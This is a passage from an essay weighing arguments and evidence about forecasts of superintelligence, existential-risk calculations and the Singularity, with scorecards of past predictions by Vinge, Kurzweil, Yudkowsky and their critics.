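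The critic was right about which probability matters, but it need not be tiny. Suppose that ten thousand researchers together cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. Each researcher's share is one in a million, the same as the driver's risk. With eight billion people alive, that share is worth 8,000 lives, not counting future generations. A person who accepts those figures has a strong reason to work on AI safety without relying on the 10^58. The figures are invented, though, and Szabo would ask where the percentage point came from. We know the odds in elections because there have been thousands of them, but there has never been an AI catastrophe of this kind.

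Ignoring all probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million, does not settle the matter. Suppose each of ten thousand people has a separate chance of one in ten million of preventing a disaster. Together they have a chance of about one in a thousand, which is surely worth taking, but none of them would act if they all followed the rule.

### Thorstad's objection

The replies to Szabo are about how likely people are to save the future. David Thorstad, the philosopher who disputes the intelligence explosion, instead asks how much future there would be to save. He argues that if existential risk is high and stays high, the future is probably short. People who work on existential risk tend to think it is high. Newberry lists the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 17 percent for the next century and a median estimate of 19 percent for extinction before 2100 among participants at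 a 2008 conference in Oxford. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave 1 percent.

Suppose each century is worth *v*, and in each one there is a chance *r* that humanity dies out before enjoying it. We get the first century's value with probability 1 − *r*, the second's with probability (1 − *r*)^2, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)^2 + *v*(1 − *r*)^3 + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

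At a risk of 20 percent, that is 0.8*v*/0.2, or 4*v*. Now suppose that a great effort halves this century's risk, to 10 percent, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises from 80 percent to 90 percent, so every term grows by an eighth, and the future is worth 4.5*v*. The effort has added half a century's worth of value. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds

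*f* × *v*

which does not depend on *r*. A higher risk gives people more danger to remove, but it also leaves less beyond it to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only *v*.

If surviving this century guaranteed Bostrom's 10^58 future lives, raising the chance of survival by ten percentage points would be worth 10^57 lives. If each century holds 11 billion lives, as in Newberry's estimate for Earth, Thorstad's formula values the same increase at 5.5 billion lives. That is still a very good reason to prevent extinction, but one can sensibly compare it with the benefits of curing diseases or ending poverty.

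The formula assumes that every century is worth the same, but a civilisation that spread through space would grow. Growth adds less than one might expect, because the risk ends most of these futures long before they become large. If the civilisation's value rose with the cube of time, like the volume of a sphere expanding at a steady speed, and the risk stayed at 20 percent a century, halving this century's risk would add about 300*v*, or some three trillion lives. The chance of surviving even a million years at that level of risk is about one in 10^969.

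### If the danger passes

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant. On this view, we live in an unusually dangerous period because people have learned how to destroy themselves but not yet how to prevent it. If they get through it, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there, a condition Ord calls existential security. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and lower, but constant, in every later century. Halving this century's risk would then add the following amounts.

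| Risk in each later century | Value of the future | Gain from halving this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 4*v* | 0.5*v* |
| 1 percent | 80*v* | 10*v* |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,000*v* | 1,000*v* |
| 1 in 10 million | 8 million *v* | 1 million *v* |

The third row roughly describes a future in which people have removed every danger of their own making and only natural ones remain. Newberry estimates that a species like ours could then expect to last about a million years. Even that level of risk is too high for the futures with the largest totals. To have an even chance of surviving for a billion years, humanity would need an average risk of about one in fourteen million per century.

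The risk must also fall soon. If it stayed at 20 percent per century for ten centuries before dropping to one in 10,000, halving this century's risk would add about 135*v* instead of 1,000*v*. With twenty such centuries, it would add about 15*v*. So a defender has to show that the risk will fall very far within a few centuries and never go back up for long.

There are some reasons to think the risk of extinction might fall. Newberry points out that people have already reduced one risk by tracking asteroids. Settlements on other planets would protect humanity from a supervolcano or an engineered plague on Earth, though probably not from a hostile AI that could follow the settlers. A well-designed superintelligence might guard against other dangers. But the people who worry most about this century usually blame new technology, and they have to explain why the inventions of later centuries won't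 be as dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues consider the possibility that superintelligence will lead to a doomsday device that is cheap and easy to build, and write that preventing this could take extreme and novel forms of global agreement and surveillance. Such a regime would have to last for millions of years to make the large numbers reachable.

A very stable world would also not necessarily be a good one. DiGiovanni calls a condition that the world stays in for a very long time a "persistent state", and he worries that some of these states would lock in suffering. A secure dictatorship could reduce the risk of extinction as much as a secure democracy could, and the gains in the table would then be losses.

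Newberry can defend the large numbers without showing that security is likely. At worst, human-made risks cut humanity's expected million years on Earth to nothing, while lasting security could add hundreds of millions of years. Even a modest chance of security therefore outweighs a much larger chance that the risk stays high. In the table's terms, a 1 percent chance that the risk falls to one in ten million makes halving this century's risk worth about 10,000*v*. Thorstad's formula holds only for someone who is nearly certain that the risk will stay high, and it is hard to see how anybody could be that certain about the next thousand years.

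This reply is strong as long as the chance of security really is around 1 percent. A defender who can't justify that figure might lower it to one in a billion and compensate by assuming a longer and more crowded future. The argument would then have the same form as the mugger's offer, in which a bigger prize makes up for any drop in probability.

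## Is being able to imagine a future evidence for it?

Anyone who gives a distant future a 1 percent chance needs a reason for the 1 percent. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks believers in the Singularity often have no better reason than a vivid picture of it. In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the Singularity, with a sceptical introduction titled *Waiting for the Rapture*. In his contribution, Pinker wrote that being able to visualize a future "is not evidence that it is likely or even possible". He listed futures that people had promised in his childhood: domed cities, underwater cities, mile-high buildings, nuclear-powered cars and commuting by jet pack.

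Pinker does not doubt that machines can think; his complaint is about evidence. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he accepts that reasoning can be a physical process of calculation, and in a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he calls artificial intelligence "an existence proof" of that idea.

No law of physics rules out anything on his list. Engineers flew a jet pack in 1961, for about twenty seconds at a time. The architect Frank Lloyd Wright drew a mile-high tower in 1956, and the tallest building today is about half that height. These things failed because they cost too much, or because hardly anyone wanted them once they saw what was involved. Many people want a cure for ageing or a machine that does their work, so if those forecasts fail, it will be for other reasons.

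Pinker also listed only failures, but Jules Verne imagined a trip to the Moon in 1865, and other writers imagined pocket telephones. People picture things that will happen, things that could happen but won't, and things that cannot happen, such as a mind that lives a million years in one second. So being able to picture a future clearly is very little evidence of which kind it is.

### From "if" to "then"

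In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, explains how a mere possibility can come to look like a fact. He describes statements that begin with a technology somebody might develop one day and end with a consequence that people must deal with now.

His clearest example is about ageing. It begins with the harmless claim that if doctors could ever stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. Then somebody starts to discuss the treatment as though it were on its way. Finally, people treat the moral question as a present one, and anyone who doubts that the research will succeed as an accomplice to murder, though nobody has offered evidence that the treatment is coming.

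Nordmann thinks this does harm because people have limited moral attention. In his example, ethicists who worry about machines that read thoughts may overlook deep-brain stimulation, in which electrodes already change patients' movements and moods when switched on. The physicist Richard Jones met Nordmann at a working group on the ethics of human enhancement. In *Against nanoethics*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, Jones recalls that Nordmann opened by saying he wasn't really in favour of studying the subject at all.

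Nordmann and Rip (2009) recall in *Mind the gap revisited* that three Toronto researchers warned in 2003 that nanotechnology would face a moratorium unless the gap between its science and its ethics closed. This gave ethicists a reason to hurry, and the quickest way for them to get ahead of the science was to write about things that did not exist.

The opening of Vernor Vinge's essay on the Singularity fits Nordmann's diagnosis, though Vinge later discusses how the Singularity might fail to happen. Vinge writes that we are on the edge of a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, and gives its cause as "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater-than-human intelligence". In the next sentence he writes that science "may" achieve this by several means, and adds in brackets that having several is another reason for confidence. He puts the "then" before the "if",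 so he tells readers that the event is imminent before he tells them that it is uncertain. His point about several means is a real argument and needs a separate answer.

Nordmann is less fair to Nick Bostrom. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann accuses him of treating an uncertain outcome as one that is just as likely as not, and compares this to creationists demanding equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof. But Bostrom asked people to consider the possibility, not to treat it as an even bet. Biologists also have a great deal of evidence against creationism, and nobody in 2006 had comparable evidence against human-level AI by 2050. Nordmann is right that Bostrom's sentence contains no positive evidence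 for human-level AI by then, and someone could write the same sentence about fusion-powered cars.

Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where governments first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. Nobody, he wrote, was calling for an ethics of life under water. But in 2023 Australia and Tuvalu signed a treaty that lets Tuvaluans move to Australia and recognises that Tuvalu will remain a state even if the sea covers its land. This supports his view more than it weakens it, because the diplomats began planning for the consequences of warming after scientists had established that it was happening.

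Nordmann also suggests that a scenario deserves attention today if it is used to justify research that somebody is already funding. In 2007 superintelligence hardly met this test. By the 2020s companies were spending billions of dollars with superintelligence as their stated goal, so by Nordmann's test a critic can examine their forecasts without being credulous.

### Extending a trend

Many forecasters would answer Pinker that they rely on graphs rather than imagination. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008), in the *IEEE Spectrum* report, disputes such graphs. Nordmann, born in 1956, doubts that he has seen as much change as his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and lived to see cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. One reader commented that he had the same impression until he listed what had changed since about 1957 and decided he was wrong. Neither list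 settles the matter, because there is no agreed way to compare the importance of, say, antibiotics and the internet.

Nordmann's better example is a forecast about paralysed patients who spell out words through a brain implant. They managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute in 2006. Workshop participants noted that at "a similar rate of progress" such communication might match natural speech by 2020.

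That phrase could describe two kinds of growth, and neither has patients reaching the speed of ordinary speech in 2020. People speak at about 150 words a minute, which is roughly 7,200 bits at eight bits a letter. If the rate kept multiplying by twenty every four years, patients would reach that speed in about 2013. If it kept rising by 38 bits every four years, they would reach only 173 bits a minute by 2020, or about four words. Many curves fit two data points, so the data could support almost any date.

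Nordmann objected that each bit took intense concentration, and that researchers would need to know far more about how thoughts relate to brain processes. In 2023 a Stanford team enabled a woman who had lost her speech to communicate at 62 words a minute, about two-fifths of normal speed. The team's software decoded the signals her brain sent when she tried to move her mouth, not her thoughts. So the forecast was some years too early, and the progress came partly from a change of method that no one could have predicted from the graph.

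A trend can support a near-term forecast when people understand what drives it and expect that to continue. Moore's Law held for decades partly because, as Nordmann points out, chip companies adopted it as a schedule and spent vast sums to keep to it. But a trend forecasts only the quantity it tracks. Chalmers made this point about predictions of AI that extrapolated from hardware. Chip speeds don't measure progress in finding the right algorithms, which he thought was the larger obstacle.

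The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called a related mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. A researcher gets a program to do something simple that people do by thinking, and concludes that the work is leading to a thinking machine. Dreyfus replied that calling it a first step already assumes a successful last step. A person who climbs a hill has gone up, but will not reach the sky by carrying on. In the version that *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"* discusses, a monkey that climbs a tree claims to have made progress towards the Moon.

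The monkey could have seen, by looking up, that its method would stop working at the top of the tree. Researchers can seldom see so clearly where a method will stop working, though Dreyfus thought he could. He advised in 1965 that nobody could do anything directly to produce humanlike intelligence in machines, and as late as 2012 he saw no reason to think that researchers were making progress towards it. The fallacy he described is a good reason to ask of any early success what the next steps are and whether the same method will work for them, but it can't show that the method will fail.

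Seymour Papert, a pioneer of AI, replied to Dreyfus at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). One of its headings, "The Unthinkable Fallacy", is a good name for the reverse of the error Pinker described. Being unable to imagine how a machine could do something is poor evidence that no machine will.

### How hard is the brain?

Ray Kurzweil argued that reverse-engineering the brain was manageable because the genome contains its design and compresses to about 50 million bytes. He concluded that the brain must be at least 100 million times simpler than it looks. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science writer John Horgan answers that neuroscientists and geneticists had kept discovering deeper levels of complexity for a decade or two. He adds that the first draft of the human genome had brought little medical benefit after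 ten years.

Kurzweil was right that a short recipe can produce something complicated. A few lines of code can print a billion digits of pi. But someone who has only the digits may never guess the code, and scientists who have the genome still need to learn how a growing embryo uses it. The genome's size limits how much information evolution put into it, but is little help in predicting how long scientists will take to understand what it produces.

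Horgan's evidence is now out of date, however. In 2023 regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease, the sort of payoff he found missing. The brain's complexity is also an obstacle only for forecasts that depend on copying or decoding it, such as forecasts about uploading. The engineers who built the language models of the 2020s borrowed a loose idea of connected neurons before neuroscientists had explained how the rest of the brain works.

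### What physics allows and what people can build

K. Eric Drexler had an answer to the charge of mere imagination long before Pinker made it. In *Engines of Creation* he separated predicting discoveries from designing machines, which people tend to confuse. Nobody can predict what scientists will discover, since anyone who could would already have made the discovery. But an engineer can work out what a machine based only on known science would do, even when no existing tool could make it. Drexler later called this exploratory engineering. The designer uses well-understood effects, allows wide margins for error and does not try to find the best design, so the result is a lower limit on what is possible.

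A typical calculation asks whether heat would make an assembler's arm too shaky to place atoms. Suppose the tip of the arm resists being pushed aside with a stiffness *s*. At temperature *T*, heat moves it by a typical distance of

√(*kT*/*s*)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, with a stiffness of 25 newtons a metre, the tip would wander by about 0.013 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in a diamond are 0.154 nanometres apart, twelve times as far. An arm that stiff could therefore aim at one atom without hitting the next. This is evidence about the world, and someone who only pictured a tiny robot would not have it.

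Rockets are the best precedent for the method. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation that relates the speed a rocket gains to the speed of its exhaust and to the ratio between its full and empty weights:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(full weight/empty weight)

A rocket that burns hydrogen and oxygen expels its exhaust at about 4.5 kilometres a second. To reach orbit, it has to gain about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. It must therefore weigh about eight times as much full as empty, which is difficult but not absurd. Engineers launched the first satellite in 1957, 54 years after Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation behind this calculation.

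Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation, published in 1903, could not have shown that a rocket would reach orbit 54 years later, or ever. Starting in 1958, American physicists working on Project Orion designed a spaceship propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. They found nothing in the physics that ruled it out. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, the government stopped funding the project, and nobody has built such a ship.

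Jones's objection to Drexler concerns what the calculations leave out. He accepts that molecular machines are possible, since every living cell is full of them. But cells use soft, floppy parts that work because heat shakes them and surfaces stick together, while Drexler's rigid gears and arms would have to work despite both effects. Jones has asked how small pieces of diamond would keep their shape when atoms at a surface tend to rearrange themselves, and how a machine that needs a perfectly clean interior would let raw materials in and keep water out. Above all, he has asked for the sequence of steps from present tools to the first assembler.

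The arm calculation answers none of these questions, because it describes a finished arm and nobody knows how to make the first one. Nordmann distinguishes what is physically possible, which is anything that does not contradict the laws of nature, from what is technically possible, which is only what people can build. He thinks promoters of nanotechnology treat the first as if it were the second. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council similarly found that researchers could do calculations on Drexler's proposals, but that nobody could reliably predict the speeds and error rates such systems would eventually achieve.

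Calculations of what is possible are still useful. They can rule things out, as the speed of light rules out the most extreme claims about fast minds. They can also give researchers reason to try for a goal. But a dispute over dates needs another kind of evidence. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson grants that within a century people may have built molecular robots and superintelligent machines and uploaded their brains. He only thinks this is less likely than Kurzweil's readers suppose, and a calculation like Drexler's could not settle who is right.

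### Events without precedents

The artist and scholar Dejan Grba doubts that anyone can attach useful odds to these events. His *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) defines speculation as thinking beyond the facts by combining imagination with extrapolation from what people know. He notes that science fiction depends on a "novum", an invention that readers can imagine within the story but that need not be possible. He suspects that, because so many engineers grew up on such stories, these inventions have passed into forecasts without anyone checking them.

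Grba's main argument is that machines as intelligent as people, superintelligence and the Singularity would all be unique events. A weather forecaster who says there is a 30 percent chance of rain can look back at a thousand days with the same forecast and count how often it rained, but nobody can do this for the Singularity. Grba adds that researchers lack a precise definition of intelligence with which to measure progress, and he concludes that most speculation about AI cannot legitimately guide policy.

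The point about unique events is right within limits, but it doesn't favour either side. Someone who is confident that the next thirty years will not bring superintelligence is also forecasting without a record to check. People sometimes have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and they usually look for parts of the event that have happened. Before the first atomic bomb, for example, physicists could measure uranium in a laboratory, and engineers had already built large factories.

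Grba also mistakenly writes that Bostrom assumes superintelligence is possible without explaining how it could arise. An early chapter of *Superintelligence* describes several ways it might, including machine learning, brain emulation and the improvement of human brains. A reader may find these unconvincing, but the right response is to examine them one at a time.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

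David Chalmers set out the case for an intelligence explosion so that people could do exactly that. He calls a machine at least as intelligent as an average person AI, and a machine more intelligent than any person AI+. AI++ is at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. People will build AI within centuries, unless something prevents it.
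2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, with the same exception.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, again with that exception.

If all three premises are true, there will be AI++ unless what Chalmers calls a defeater prevents it. Chalmers allows centuries for this, so his argument is far more cautious than Vinge's. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard an early version as a talk and complained, in a review that IEET published, that Chalmers defined none of his terms and gave no reasons for his premises. In the paper, Chalmers defines his terms and argues for his premises.

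Chalmers's argument that there will be AI relies mainly on brain emulation. He reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to copy how it works, and that the copy would be as intelligent as the original. The word "eventually" is the doubtful part. In his reply to critics, Chalmers allows until the end of this century to simulate cells and their connections well, another century for details inside the neurons, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science".

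Chalmers also argued that because evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, engineers who can plan ahead should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone asking how hard it was to evolve would live on a planet where it had. Our own existence is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence is easy to produce. Chalmers thought this problem serious enough to give the argument a secondary role.

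The step from AI to AI+ should follow if people reach AI by a method they can easily improve. Having children is not such a method, since, as Chalmers remarks, better sex does not produce genius babies. Brain emulation isn't one either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. But programmers can nearly always improve a program, and an AI that learns from data can learn from more data or with a better algorithm. This last case has turned out to be the relevant one, since machine learning has produced all the leading systems of the 2020s. To his credit, Chalmers did not rest the argument on any one route.

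Good's argument supplies the last premise, which depends on proportionate gains in design ability. David Thorstad doubts that these gains would continue for long. Chalmers thought his argument might depend largely on them, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 published commentaries on his paper focused on them.

A teacher in one of his audiences illustrated the difficulty with a parody of Good's argument. If we taught a superteacher to surpass every existing teacher, it could produce still better teachers, since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one. We may be unable to train the first superteacher, or the limits of pupils' brains may soon shrink the gains. Because the parody has the same form as Good's argument, the form alone cannot show that an explosion would happen. Believers also need a reason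 to think that machines differ from pupils, and they have a fairly good one, because engineers can give a machine more memory and faster chips.

Chalmers acknowledges that there could be defeaters, by which he means anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some are circumstances, such as a war, an accident or an energy shortage. Others are motives, since people might decide not to build such machines, or the machines might see no advantage in building successors. He thinks motives are the more likely obstacle. When he asked at the West Point military academy whether the American government would stop people from developing such machines, the consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power might then build them first.

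Another gap is that machines might keep getting better at programming without getting any better at making peace or finding cures, which he calls a correlation obstacle. He expects enough abilities to improve together to make the explosion interesting, but says how far they will do so is an open question.

In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one half and wrote that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He gave no probability for the argument as a whole, and the argument doesn't yield one. Its conclusion is conditional on there being no defeaters, so anyone estimating the chance that superintelligence will actually arrive must also estimate the chance of a defeater. The argument is useful because a sceptic must say which premise is false. By Chalmers's count, only three of his seven wholehearted critics addressed it in detail.

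### Multiplying the steps

Neither a physical calculation nor a trend gives a probability for a long series of steps that nobody has tried. A forecaster who wants one has to estimate each step and multiply. Take the forecast that by some date an upload will run a million times faster than a person. It needs six things to happen:

1. Engineers can scan a whole human brain in enough detail.
2. Scientists can work out from the scan what each neuron does.
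3. Engineers can build computers powerful enough to run the model.
4. The model works as that person's mind.
5. Engineers can run it a million times faster without losing anything that matters.
6. Somebody pays for it, and no government stops them.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that each step has an 80 percent chance, given that the ones before it have succeeded. The chance of all six is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

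So someone who finds every part of the story likely should still bet almost three to one against the whole. Even the 80 percent estimates could be too high. Nordmann noticed that experts are suspicious of extraordinary claims in their own field but have to take colleagues from other fields on trust. A neuroscientist may doubt the second step and assume that the chips will be ready, while a chip designer does the reverse.

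Multiplying the probabilities of stages can also mislead badly. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver described six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall, and Trump won. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than anyone had thought, so his chance at the sixth should be well above half. People who estimate all the stages in advance find it hard to imagine how much the earlier successes would change their minds.

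The same goes for the upload. If each 80 percent is an estimate for one step on its own, the chance that all six happen could be anywhere from 0 to 80 percent.

| How the six steps are related, if each has an 80 percent chance on its own | Chance of all six |
|---|---|
| The steps conflict, so that success at some makes others fail | As low as 0 |
| The steps are independent | 26 percent |
| Half the possible worlds are good at technology (95 percent a step) and half are not (65 percent a step) | 41 percent |
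| Whatever lets one step succeed lets them all succeed | 80 percent |

The third row is probably the most realistic, because a world in which scientists have managed to read a whole human brain is likely to be rich and peaceful and to have excellent computers, which would make the later steps easier. A critic can also make any forecast look hopeless by splitting it into smaller steps and giving each the same 80 percent probability. The same forecast would have a 7 percent chance if it were split into twelve steps.

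Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon offer a different defence, which Vinge had put in brackets. They compare an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes, which arose many times in different ways, and argue that people underestimate outcomes that many routes can reach. An experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel supports their claim about how people judge such outcomes. Her subjects could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, or at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red, putting the marble back after each draw. Most preferred the first bet to an even bet, and an even bet to the second, although the first had a 48 percent chance of winning and the second 52 percent.

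If there were three independent routes to superintelligence, each with a 26 percent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.26)^3 ≈ 0.6

But listing the routes to an outcome can inflate an estimate of its probability, just as listing the steps it requires can deflate one. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people what share of deaths have natural causes, and the average answer was 58 percent. When they asked other people separately about heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, the answers added up to 73 percent. Naming the possibilities made them seem more likely. The larger figure was nearer the true one, 92 percent, but there is no known figure against which to check estimates about superintelligence.

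Routes are seldom independent either. Machine learning, brain emulation and better human brains all require that the world avoid a catastrophe and that intelligence far beyond ours be possible and useful. Suppose each of the three routes still has a 26 percent chance overall, but they share one requirement that has only a 40 percent chance of being met. Then the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 60 percent to about 38, and adding more routes with the same requirement could not raise it above 40. A critic of the forecast would do better to look for a shared requirement like this than to add more steps to one of the routes.

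## How have the predictions and the critics fared?

People on both sides of this argument predicted what would happen and roughly when, so some of their claims can be checked, although guesses about the routes to superintelligence can't be checked against past cases. The enthusiasts have predicted how capable AI would become much better than their critics, though most expected progress sooner than it came. Few of their predictions about brains, bodies and molecules have come true so far. Nothing has yet tested the speed-up factors and numbers of minds that make superlative forecasts so large.

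| Who and when | What they said | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" by 2000 | Wrong |
| Drexler, 1986 | Physics allows molecular assemblers (a claim with no deadline) | Nobody has built one |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence within thirty years; surprise if before 2005 or after 2030 | Missed 2023; the wider range is still open |
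| Yudkowsky, 1996 | "The numbers match in: 2021" | Close for computing power, wrong for the Singularity |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | Transhuman AI "inside of five years", given a Manhattan Project and as much computing power as a brain | Nobody tried it on his terms; probably far too little computing |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | First upload around 2040 | Not due; a long way off |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A machine that passes for human by 2029 | Not due; likely |
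| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity in 2045 | Not due |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | Medicine starts adding more than a year of life per year this decade | Not due; no sign of it |
| Aaronson, 2008 | Human-level AI is "many more centuries or millennia" away (a guess) | Looks far too slow |
| Horgan, 2008 | The Singularity is not near, because brain science is too primitive | Right about brain science, wrong that AI had to wait for it |
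| Carrico, 2009 | The groups promoting these ideas are "not serious organizations" | Fair then, but a poor guide to their influence |
| Carrico, 2013 | AI's champions "have always only failed" when they expected it soon | True of the past, misleading about the next decade |

### The early dates

Vinge gave a range of years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. Because the range ends in 2030, his prediction can be proved wrong, which could never happen if people kept repeating "thirty years from now."

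In the body of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, which meant by March 2023. In the abstract, which The Decoder reprints with the essay, he predicted only that people would have "the technological means" to create it by then. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It could pass a bar exam but was not generally considered superhuman. If the language models of 2026 do lead to superintelligence, the abstract will have been about right and the prediction in the body a few years too early.

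Vinge did well on some less famous points. He thought the software would be tricky and involve many false starts, so intelligent machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. He also reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop expected computers to match the brain in ten to forty years (2002 to 2032). Ege Erdil estimates that a brain does about 10^15 operations a second, a speed the fastest supercomputer reached in 2008 and a single AI chip reached in 2022.

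Vernor Vinge expected that if hardware progress was going to level off and prevent a Singularity, it would do so in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate enough of the design work. Clock speeds did stall around 2005, but the cause was heat, and chip companies kept improving performance by putting more processors on each chip.

Yudkowsky's date of 2021 comes from the essay that describes the recursion of two years, one year and six months. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes the passage, which says to combine current computing speeds, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. It is unclear whether he meant that computers would match the brain in 2021 or that the Singularity would happen then. If he meant the computers, he was off by about a year. If he meant the Singularity, he was wrong, even if we add the four years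 the recursion was supposed to take.

Papworth compared the passage to an old joke that Elvis impersonators had grown in number from 170 to 85,000 and would make up a third of humanity by 2019. The comparison is a little unfair, since chips did keep improving. Yudkowsky's mistake was to assume that AI would arrive as soon as the hardware was good enough. He had dropped the idea by 2008, when he wrote in a comment on Aaronson's blog that Moore's Law was no use for predicting when AI would arrive.

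Yudkowsky's 1998 claim was bolder. He wrote that the Singularity would come between an hour and a year after his transhuman AI. He thought that building the AI with much less computing power than a brain's would take ten years instead of five, and that a substantial fraction of the Internet at the time would be enough. He concluded that humanity had "passed the point of no return in 1996".

The Internet of 1998 connected about 37 million computers, and a good one performed perhaps 10^8 operations a second. Running together for ten years, they would have supplied about 10^24 operations. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at around 2 × 10^25, twenty times as many, and GPT-4 was nowhere near transhuman. The claim still isn't physically absurd, because on Erdil's estimate a person's brain performs only about 6 × 10^23 operations by the age of twenty. Yudkowsky's stated reason for expecting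 a Singularity was "Because I, personally, think I can do it," but nobody in 1998 knew how to make a machine learn as efficiently as a brain.

### Kurzweil's scorecard

Kurzweil has made more dated predictions than anyone else in this literature, and several people have graded them. He predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. The New Republic's review of his latest book reverses these years. In 1999 he predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029, and he later bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on it.

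That forecast looks good. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a model, and the judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. The bet uses a harder test, with two-hour interviews, but it has three years left. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, Kurzweil now thinks he was too cautious, because a current AI has to play dumb to seem human.

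Kurzweil's overall record is much worse than he thinks. He reviewed 108 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and judged 89 of them entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, examined his record in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). Armstrong, in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), split the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers marked and a second group of volunteers marked separately. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results of a later assessment, in which 34 volunteers marked 105 of his statements about 2019.

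| Who marked the predictions | True or mostly true | Undecided or partly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, for 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| The second group, for 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| The 34 volunteers, for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Much of the gap between the first two rows comes from how loosely one reads the predictions, and a forecaster who may choose the loosest reading afterward will rarely be wrong. Kurzweil said in 2005 that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothes and surroundings. Rennie replied that if smartphones counted, much of Kurzweil's audience already had such computers in their pockets when he made the prediction. Kurzweil had also written that people who spoke different languages would commonly use translation software on the phone, and he defended this by pointing to apps released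 at the very end of 2009.

Still, getting 30 or 40 percent right is respectable for specific claims about a world ten years away. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. But Armstrong admitted he had no proper baseline, because nobody had asked other people in 1999 to make the same forecasts.

One reader of the audit noticed in 2020 that Kurzweil's forecasts about software had held up better than his forecasts about hardware and biology. Carbon nanotube chips had not arrived, but speech recognition, live captions and machine translation had all started to work well, some years late. The 34 volunteers who marked his forecasts for 2019 unanimously rejected five, all about virtual reality or lifelike video calls. Two others, that most lessons and most meetings would take place remotely, came true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic.

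### The critics' record

Critics of the Singularity seldom gave dates, so it is harder to judge how accurate they were. Aaronson is an exception. In *The Singularity Is Far* he wrote that, if forced to guess, he would put human-level AI centuries or even millennia away, though he allowed that a surprise could prove him wrong. He had also explained why such guesses are worth little, noting that before Fermat's Last Theorem was proved, even the greatest mathematicians could not say anything useful about how far off the proof was.

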